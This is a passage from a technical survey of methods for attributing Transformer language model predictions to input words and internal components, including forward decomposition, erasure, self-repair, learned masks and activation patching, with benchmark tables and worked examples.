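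On Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, DePass did clearly better on comprehensiveness than gradient times input, integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP and three attention-based scores. The methods were about equal on sufficiency, with attention slightly ahead. The comparison did not include relevance propagation or ALTI-Logit, which are more serious competitors.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on mixing, Hong and colleagues put a false statement before a question and trained linear classifiers to detect untruthful content in the residual stream. An existing method, TACS, masks the tokens at the positions where the classifiers detect such content. But the content may have come from elsewhere in the text, so DePass traces the classifiers' signal back to the input tokens and masks the same number of tokens as TACS, chosen by this tracing. The table gives accuracy on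 CounterFact, a set of factual prompts.

| Model | Question only | With false statement | TACS masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.5% | 10.2% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.2% | 9.5% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 39.4% | 6.5% | 23.9% | 29.7% |

DePass did better in ten of twelve comparisons across the two datasets, and did worse only on the second, TruthfulQA, with both Qwen2 models. The result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is some of the best evidence that a forward decomposition still carries useful information through 80 layers. The test is coarse, though, because the false claim sits in one inserted sentence, and a method can help a great deal by finding that sentence's key words without ranking the rest of the prompt correctly.

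The main computational demand of DePass is memory, because it stores a vector for every pair of a position and an input token. In Llama 2 7B, which uses 4,096 numbers per position, a 1,000-token input requires about 4 billion numbers at a single layer, compared with 4 million for the ordinary residual stream. Hong and colleagues say that finer analyses require processing the parts in groups, which takes longer. For internal components, DePass saves time. It scored the 11,008 neurons of one layer in Llama 2 7B in 7 seconds, while switching them off one by one took 321 seconds.

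### ALTI-Logit against relevance propagation

Arras and colleagues were the first to compare ALTI-Logit with relevance propagation, each of which had already beaten weaker methods. They used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, with at least one noun of the other number between the subject and the verb. They applied both methods to the difference between the two verbs' logits, using only sentences where the model chose correctly, and checked whether the highest scores fell on the subject.

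The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a token of the subject always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second, and so on.

| Method | GPT-2 small (12 layers) | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
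| Length of the gradient vector | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit does best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models. Arras and colleagues conclude that the quality of explanations differs between model families, but can't yet explain why. The number of layers is unlikely to explain the difference, because all three decompositions did slightly better on the 48-layer GPT-2 than on the 12-layer one, while in the Llama family ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP did worse on the larger model and CP-LRP did better. On BERT, where ALTI-Logit doesn't apply, AttnLRP's score fell from 0.71 with 12 layers to 0.58 with 24.

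Part of the difference may come from a marker at the beginning of the text, to which ALTI-Logit gives a high score in Llama. If the marker always ranked first, the subject could score at most 0.5. But Arras and colleagues also counted how often the subject was among the top two tokens, which is possible even when the marker ranks first. On the smaller Llama model, this happened in 69 per cent of cases with ALTI-Logit and 88 per cent with AttnLRP, so the marker can't explain the whole gap.

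The benchmark measures plausibility, like Ding and Koehn's agreement test, and its results are sensitive to details of its design. Ferrando and colleagues had used a similar benchmark that counted the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. They reported about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, whereas Arras and colleagues found 0.81. On a measure based only on the signs of the scores, all three decompositions did worse than random. Arras and colleagues blame the measure, which assumes that every word other than the subject should have a negative score or none.

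### What frozen attention hides

DePass and ALTI-Logit share CP-LRP's drawback that a word gets no credit for directing attention. In the earlier prompt that lists the capitals of France and Italy and asks for Italy's, suppose that a head would add 5 to the logit of "Rome" if it attended only to the position of "Rome", and −3 if it attended only to the position of "Paris". With attention weights of 0.9 on "Rome" and 0.1 on "Paris", the head adds 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2. If the question named France instead, the weights might be reversed, and the head would add 0.5 − 2.7 = −2.2. The word "Italy" in the question makes a difference of 6.4, but a decomposition with frozen attention gives it zero for its effect on this head's weights, even though the scores add up to exactly 4.2.

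Deletion tests may not reveal the omission. Removing "Rome" badly damages the prediction, so a method that ranks it first will score well on comprehensiveness even if it ranks "Italy" far too low. The omission should matter most in tasks where the question determines which of several candidate answers is correct, and people often use language models for such tasks.

Hong and colleagues name this as a limitation of DePass and explain why it is hard to remove. An attention score is a product of two vectors, the query and the key. If each is a sum of 1,000 token parts, their product has a million terms, most of which involve two different tokens. Any method that gives each token a single score must therefore choose how to divide these interactions between tokens, as contextual decomposition did with gates.

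The comparison by Arras and colleagues is a limited test of how much freezing attention weights worsens attributions. In GPT-2 and BERT, AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ only in that AttnLRP lets relevance flow into the attention weights, which CP-LRP freezes. Letting relevance flow into them raised the mean reciprocal rank on BERT-base from 0.64 to 0.71 but lowered it on GPT-2 small from 0.71 to 0.63, so freezing attention isn't always worse for finding the subject of a verb. The subject's own vector presumably encodes whether it is singular or plural, so words that only direct attention matter little in this task.

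### Models without a plain residual sum

ALTI-Logit assumes that each layer's output reaches the end of the network unchanged except for the final normalization. This assumption fails in BERT because Post-LN rescales the whole stream after every addition. Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to Llama without much trouble but decided against extending it to BERT, which would have required a substantial redesign. Methods that carry the parts through every layer handle Post-LN more easily because they can divide each part by the same factor as the stream.

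Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, change how layer outputs are added to the residual stream. The model keeps several copies of the stream, and learned weights determine how each layer mixes the copies, reads from them and writes to them. If these weights are constant, a forward decomposition can apply them to each token's part and the total stays exact, though memory use grows with the number of copies. ALTI-Logit would have to multiply each layer's contribution by all the later mixing weights. If a copy kept 90 per cent of its content at each layer and got none of the rest back from the other copies, 12 per cent of a contribution would remain after 20 layers. Ignoring the mixing weights would then overstate the contribution about eightfold.

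In some versions, the model computes the mixing weights from the stream. Holding these weights fixed would again keep the total exact, but it would hide any influence a word has through them, as with attention. The tests of ALTI-Logit and DePass described here all used models with an ordinary residual sum, so they don't show how large that hidden influence would be.

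## Removing words and masking representations

Relevance propagation and forward decomposition need a rule for every operation in the network, so they can fail on a new architecture. Erasure avoids such rules by deleting a word, running the model again and recording how the output changes. The same code works for a one-layer LSTM, a 94-layer Transformer or a closed model, provided the model returns probabilities. This makes erasure the easiest method to adapt to deep models, but the change in output may be a poor measure of what the word contributed.

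### Leaving out one word

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored words by the relative change in a classifier's error. Let $S(x)$ be the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The importance of word $i$ is then

$$I_i(x) = \frac{S(x \setminus i) - S(x)}{S(x)}$$

The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the order used here matches the signs of the reported scores. If deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.3, $S$ rises from 0.105 to 1.204 and the word scores 10.4. A drop from 0.6 to 0.2 also divides the probability by three, but the word scores only 2.2 because the initial probability was lower.

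On sentences from film reviews, "masterpiece" had an average score of 104 for a bidirectional LSTM, 32 for an ordinary LSTM and 3.3 for a simple recurrent network. Li and colleagues suggest that gates help LSTMs focus on words that express sentiment. Part of the difference may come from dividing by $S(x)$, which inflates a confident classifier's scores. The bidirectional LSTM was also the most accurate of the three.

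Scores can be negative, which helps identify words that cause errors. In the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose correct label is negative, "revelatory" scored −0.90, meaning that deleting it removed 90 per cent of the classifier's error.

Li and colleagues also erased single units in a small part-of-speech tagger with two hidden layers. Even in this shallow network, losing one unit mattered less in the higher layers, where the information was spread over more units.

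The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is a simple example of the problem. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the output is 1. Setting either input alone to zero leaves the output at 1, so each input scores 0, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. The scores add up to 0 while the total change is 1, so single-word erasure does not satisfy completeness. SHAP would give each input 0.5, the average of its effect when removed first (0) and when removed second (1).

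Deleting words in pairs would reveal the dependence, but three words may each be able to replace the others, and larger sets quickly become too numerous to try. Li and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's decision. In the example, this search could return both inputs. But it finds only one set that matters and doesn't measure how much each word in it contributed.

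### When later layers compensate

A deep network can have the same kind of redundancy between its own components. When a researcher removes the output of one attention layer, the information that layer used usually remains in the residual stream, and a later layer may use it to make up for the missing output.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to the logit through the residual stream, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although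 one might expect it to be larger because later layers lose an input they rely on.

In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer. Some late feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less after the replacement. Across 1,209 factual prompts, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit when the replacement was in the middle layers. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain why the model tolerated the replacements.

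Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, but self-repair also occurs after a single attention head is removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the removal. Multiplying a deletion score by a constant therefore cannot correct it for self-repair.

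Part of the repair requires no response from another layer. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. If $s$ is the scaling factor before the removal and $s'$ the factor after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

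Suppose the logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalization offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. By a rough estimate, normalization offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda recommend against replacing a head's output with zeros, because this changes the length of the stream more than replacing it with the head's output on other text.

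### Does compensation grow with depth?

The most direct measurement suggests that deletion becomes more informative in larger models, even though more layers offer more opportunities for repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave six Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They removed the heads that retrieve the name until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits in each model, and then measured the actual loss.

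The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38. Most of the difference came from heads that suppress the name the model is about to predict. In the small model, these heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, but they subtracted less once the retrieval heads were removed. In the large model, they subtracted only 0.2 logits, so there was much less suppression to reduce.

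The small model has 24 layers and the large one 36, but they also differ in width, so depth may not explain the decline. The decline is also not universal. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, and McGrath and colleagues measured their large restoration in a 32-layer model. Depth makes repair possible, but these results don't show that deeper models repair more.

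Repair makes a deletion score wrong under some mechanisms but not others. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one always subtracts 70 per cent of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3, which is its true net effect, so the direct effect of 1 is misleading. Suppose instead that a backup component adds 0.7 only when the first component fails. Removing the first component again lowers the logit by 0.3, but this score is too low, because the component contributed the full 1 in the original run.

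Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the first mechanism explains most apparent self-repair. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the neurons that carried the answer. At $\lambda = 1$ these neurons had their normal values, at 0 they favored neither answer, and at −1 they had the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer. If another component $r$ were a dormant backup, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise once enough of the signal had gone. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

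$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For example, a component with $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -0.4$ subtracts 0.4 in the normal run and nothing when the signal is removed, so a deletion experiment records 0.4 of repair. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model.

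The proportion of opposing components may be unrepresentative, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. But *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found opposition in undisturbed models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between successive layers' additions. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so it can't be the only cause of self-repair.

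These experiments remove internal components and leave the text intact, so they do not test the effect of deleting a word from the prompt. No layer has access to a deleted word, and the model can compensate only with what the other words imply or what it learned in training. If a prompt gives an invented code and asks for it, no layer can recover the code once it has been deleted. Self-repair should therefore distort the scores of components more than the scores of words, unless the text is redundant. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) corrupted the input itself, giving a toy model sequences of 80 tokens with 30 per cent ablated, and found that a small subset of positions accounted for most of the repair.

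### Learning which words can go

An alternative to deleting words one at a time is to look for the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction. This handles the max example better, since the set must contain at least one of the two inputs. But the smallest set can misrepresent what the model did.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this problem *hindsight bias* in *How Do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020). They illustrate it with a toy task whose relevant inputs are known. A small recurrent network reads a sequence of digits and determines whether one digit occurs more often than another. If the sequence is 8 3 8 1 8 and the question is whether it contains more 8s than 1s, a single 8 is enough to produce the answer "yes". A search for the smallest sufficient set would therefore discard the other two 8s and the 1, even though the network had to count them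 to compare the totals. A faithful attribution should include every 8 and the 1, and leave out only the 3.

Their method, DiffMask, predicts the mask from the model's own hidden states. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text and store the hidden states up to a chosen layer.
2. Feed these states to a small additional network, which returns a gate $z_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token. The gates can be exactly 0 or 1.
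3. Replace each token's embedding $x_i$ with $z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)b$, where $b$ is a learned vector that stands for a missing token.
4. Run the original model on the masked text and compare the two outputs.
5. Train the small network and $b$ on many texts, leaving the original model unchanged.

The training tries to keep as few tokens as possible while the output stays close to the original:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of } z_i \ne 0\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y, \hat y) \le m$$

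Here $y$ and $\hat y$ are the outputs before and after masking, $D$ measures their difference and $m$ is the largest difference permitted. The small network has to learn one rule for all texts, based on what the model has computed so far, so it can't search each text for a subset that happens to work. On the digit task, DiffMask came closer to the known answer than the exact search because it kept the digits that the network had to count.

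De Cao and colleagues then applied DiffMask to BERT models for sentiment classification and question answering, repeating the procedure for each layer. If the gates can discard a word using the states of layer 8 but not those of layer 2, BERT has computed information by layer 8 that marks the word as dispensable. They also masked hidden states, which shows up to which layer the model needs the vector at a given position. For a deep model, these layer-by-layer results are more informative than a single heat map, because a word can be essential at the input while its position becomes unnecessary after attention has moved its content elsewhere.

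The result also depends on the gate network. If it keeps a word at layer 2, that layer may lack the information needed to discard the word, or hold it in a form that a small network cannot decode. The gate network must also be trained again for each new model or task, whereas simple erasure needs no training. Learned masks can also be applied to attention heads and other components to find circuits.

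### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues remove less in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). Deleting a word changes the length of the text, the positions of later words and the attention weights. Their method, Value Zeroing, keeps all of these fixed. In one layer at a time, it sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head, so that attention still points to the token but takes nothing from it. The score is the resulting change in the layer's output at position $i$:

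$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_i,\ \tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}\big)$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}$ the output without the value of token $j$. Because the measurement includes the residual connection, normalization and the feed-forward block, it covers parts of the layer that attention weights leave out.

Each $C_{ij}$ describes mixing within a layer and doesn't depend on the output being explained. Scoring the input words requires combining the layers, for example by multiplying their matrices as attention rollout does, and the scores then converge with depth, as in rollout. Because the attention weights are held fixed, as in DePass, the scores also omit a word's effect on those weights.

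Value Zeroing takes much more computation than a gradient. It reruns every layer once for each of a text's $n$ tokens, which amounts to about $n$ forward passes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* timed several methods on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Value Zeroing took 45.2 seconds per review, integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.5, gradient times input took 0.63, and Grad-ELLM, the paper's own combination of gradients and attention, took 0.32. For a text ten times as long, Value Zeroing needs ten times as many passes, and each pass takes longer.

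### Removal as a test of other methods

Most of the faithfulness results so far, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the token-replacement tests, also depend on removal, so the weaknesses of erasure affect the evidence about other methods too. For example, a correct attribution can look worse than it is when a text contains interchangeable words.

Removal also gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, such as a review with every third word deleted or embeddings replaced with zeros. A large change in the output may then result from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of relevant information. This problem is harder to avoid for current language models than for BERT, because most of them have no mask token and are too large to retrain on masked text.

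The soft deletion tests from the discussion of gradients are meant to be gentler. They keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score $s_i$ and set it to zero otherwise, so the amount of text that remains depends on the scores the method assigns. Scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 keep 1.2 of four words on average, while scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 keep three. Both sets rank the same word first, but the second will usually preserve the prediction better.

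*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* reports that, on film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, most established methods kept about 20, and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores beat all six established methods on the sufficiency measure, with 0.132 against 0.089 for the best of the six. Anyone who ignored the amount of retained text would conclude from this test that random scores were more faithful than integrated gradients.

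The paper corrects this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that they keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, for example, keep 35 per cent of the words. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which keeps 55 per cent of the words and leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The test repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and combines the results. The table gives the averages over five datasets for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Higher values are better in both columns, unlike in the original sufficiency measure.

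| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

All the methods beat random scores on sufficiency, so the words they ranked highest do help to preserve the prediction. On comprehensiveness, integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT did slightly worse than random. Removing the words they ranked highest changed the prediction no more than removing arbitrary words did. The text may have contained substitutes for those words, or the rankings may have been poor. The experiment used 4-bit weights for the 70-billion-parameter model and only 16 steps for integrated gradients, both of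 which may have affected the result.

Averages over datasets also need care. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both of the smaller models in the paper, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For one of them, the lead came from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.4, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, it would average 0.55, behind Value Zeroing and attention at 0.57. Controlling the amount of text removes one source of unfairness, but the inputs still contain zeroed embeddings, which the paper lists as a limitation.

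### The same output by a different route

An attribution can pass a removal test even when the words or pixels it selects affect the output through a different pathway than they do in the original input. Zhang and McMillan (2025) demonstrated this *pathway rerouting* in image classifiers in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They used the insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of their scores and averages the probability of the predicted class. They built an attribution method, EQO, that optimizes its masks directly for this test.

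On ResNet-50, EQO reached an insertion score of 0.85, compared with 0.57 for the best existing method. But its maps were fragmented. The same kind of optimization could also make the network predict a chosen class from an entirely black image in 97 per cent of cases, so the high score didn't require evidence from the original picture.

Zhang and McMillan tested whether EQO's effect passed through the channels that the original prediction depended on. To find these channels, they switched off one after another, always choosing the one that reduced the predicted probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test without these channels. EQO kept 82 per cent of its score, compared with 38 to 46 per cent for the main existing methods, so most of its effect passed through other channels.

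ClipGrad, the proposed remedy, blocks any optimization step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. With the strictest version, the insertion score fell to 0.59, still slightly above those of existing methods, and the share that survived removing the channels fell to 42 per cent.

The evidence is weaker for Transformers, and none of it comes from a language model. In DeiT-Small, a 12-layer image Transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels, choosing the patches that supported the original prediction. EQO then kept 45 per cent of its score and AttnLRP 47 per cent, so this check did not distinguish EQO, which reroutes, from AttnLRP, which was never optimized for the test. The black-image check still distinguished EQO, which produced the chosen class in 99.5 per cent of cases, from the version with ClipGrad, which did so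 in 0.1 per cent.

Training a mask rewards any way of preserving the output, so learned masks are more open to using alternative routes than ordinary erasure and gradient methods, which don't optimize the output in this way. DiffMask limits this risk by using one gate network for all texts and pushing the gates toward 0 or 1, but its objective doesn't require the masked text to produce similar hidden states. Applying the channel test to a language model would require finding the attention heads and neurons that support a prediction by removing them one at a time. Self-repair would interfere with this search because removing a component with a good backup causes only a small drop, so the search could miss that component.

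## Tracing contributions between internal components

Most of the methods described so far give each word one score for its effect through the whole network, so errors can build up over dozens of layers. Another approach measures contributions over shorter distances, either from one attention head, feed-forward block or neuron to the output, or from one component to the next. Each measurement then involves fewer nonlinear steps where errors can arise. But explaining a whole prediction requires combining many of these measurements, and errors can build up again. CD-T and DePass trace components by splitting activations into parts. Most of the methods below are instead based on what would happen if a component's activation were different.

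### Activation patching and its linear estimate

*Activation patching* compares two prompts that call for different answers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, paired a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country with the same prompt about Beijing. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt $x$, replaces the activation of one component $n$ with its value on the second prompt $x'$, and lets the rest of the network respond. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures the output, for example as the negative logarithm of the probability of "Spain", the component's effect is

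$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \text{ with } n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

A large effect means that the component carries information that distinguishes Barcelona from Beijing. A component that only encodes that the prompt asks for a country may have the same activation for both prompts, in which case replacing it has no effect even if the answer depends on it. This method has an advantage over setting activations to zero because the model produces the replacement value on some actual text.

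Every component needs its own run of the model. If one counts each neuron separately at each position, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, therefore estimates the effect from the gradient:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial n}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input applied inside the network, with the second prompt as the baseline. Each estimate is exact if everything after the component is linear, but it can be badly wrong if the replacement changes the activation a lot and the network is nonlinear over that range.

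### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues suggest ranking all components by the estimate, then running activation patching on the highest-ranked ones. This exposes components whose estimates are too high, but it misses those whose estimates are far too low, because they are never patched. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses.

One is saturated attention, which also causes trouble for AttnLRP. Suppose that a head chooses between two positions with attention scores of 8 and 0. The first position gets a weight of 0.9997. If a key from the other prompt lowers its score to −2, the weight drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.003, more than 250 times too small. The correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the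 gradient only for what comes after them:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(A_{\text{patched}} - A\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial A}$$

Here $A$ holds the attention weights that the query or key affects. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent gives an estimate of 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small. This may be common, because many layers in large models partly cancel what earlier layers added.

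To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues introduced GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers and each time blocks the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then combines the absolute values of the resulting estimates $\hat I_\ell$:

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|$$

Suppose the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one layer of a 36-layer model. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.01. The combined score is 0.038, which is closer to the true value of 0.10 but still too low. With 94 layers it would be 0.021, so the correction weakens with depth if the cancellation occurs through a single layer. GradDrop also needs more backward passes in a deeper model.

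Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Uncorrected attribution patching found the important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components. For attention components in the largest model, most of the further improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop found the neurons with the largest effects that uncorrected attribution patching had missed. For three of these neurons, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios indicate strong cancellation, but the neuron with no direct effect must have been missed for another reason, such as two indirect effects that cancelled.

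Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated texts, so it doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation usually occurs on some pairs and not on others. They also provide a statistical test that patches random groups of the remaining components to put an upper limit on the effects still missed. All these comparisons use activation patching as the standard, so where self-repair makes patching understate a component's contribution, an accurate estimate of patching's result will understate it too.

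### Relevance coefficients in place of gradients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula for attribution patching but replaced the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \rho(n)$$

The backward pass follows the rules described earlier, freezing attention weights and normalization denominators and using an equal split for gated products. The number of passes stays the same.

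The earlier normalization example shows why this can help. The first entry of the vector (3, 4) normalizes to 0.85. Patching that entry to −3 makes the output −0.85, a change of −1.70. The ordinary gradient predicts a change of −1.09. Holding the denominator fixed predicts exactly −1.70, because the patch leaves the vector's length unchanged. This rule did badly on deletions, which change the length, but a component's activations on two similar prompts are more likely to have similar lengths.

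Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, with the names swapped in the second sentence of each pair. They tested eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, with at most 7 billion parameters. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also improved the correlation by a large amount for the residual stream, but by less for attention outputs.

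The figure of 0.006 seems to conflict with the good results on Pythia 12B, which also has 36 layers. The difference probably comes from the size of the replacements. Kramár and colleagues patched single neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of single heads, whereas the test of RelP replaced the entire output of a feed-forward block. A larger replacement moves the network further from the point where the gradient is accurate, which is why Nanda had expected attribution patching to do worse on whole layers. He had also found linear estimates unreliable for the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, which works almost like a second embedding. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute some of the noise in large models to shattered gradients, but their comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of large replacements.

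A correlation of 0.956 is strong evidence that RelP finds the blocks with the largest effects. It is weaker evidence for how well RelP ranks the others, because a few large values can dominate a Pearson correlation. RelP also assigns no attribution to queries and keys, because it freezes the attention weights they produce. Queries and keys benefited most from the first correction to attribution patching, but the RelP tests did not score them. Freezing attention may also partly explain the smaller improvement on attention outputs, since these outputs can affect where later heads attend.

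In another test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced *features*, which are patterns of activation that a small additional network learns to recognize. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the circuits from RelP were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, and took less computation to find. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for half. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so this test provides no evidence about deep models.

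### Following the routes back without a second prompt

The results of patching depend on the prompt used for comparison. In one standard task, a model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. Earlier work compared these with sentences that had "01" in place of "32". Ferrando and Voita (2024) point out in *Information Flow Routes* that a model still has to pick a larger number after "01". They found that the heads that mattered in the original sentences mattered about as much in those with "01". Some of these heads became less important with "00", where any other number is larger.

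Their own method needs no second prompt. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each position and layer, and works as follows:

1. Start from the final vector at the position of the prediction.
2. List the vectors that were added to form it: the residual stream, the output of the feed-forward block, or what each head took from each position.
3. Score each of them by how close it is to the sum, using the measure from ALTI.
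4. Keep the connections whose scores exceed a threshold, such as 0.04, and repeat from the nodes they lead to.

This requires a single forward pass. For 50 prompts from the task with two names, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated form of patching. In GPT-2 Small, the routes consisted largely of the heads that patching had found, plus several that were active on almost every prompt. Those general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for sentences with three different names. A later study of multilingual models, *The Same But Different* (2024), describes the method as convenient because it needs no matched prompts, but says it tends to find larger and less specific circuits.

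The method compares each score with the threshold instead of multiplying scores across layers as ALTI does, so the scores don't converge with depth. But a route can remain in the graph even if almost nothing passes along it. Three consecutive connections with scores of 0.05 would all pass a threshold of 0.04, although the product of their scores is 0.000125. Deeper models allow longer chains of such connections. The search also starts from the whole final vector rather than the logit of the predicted word, so a component can be part of a route without favoring that word over another.

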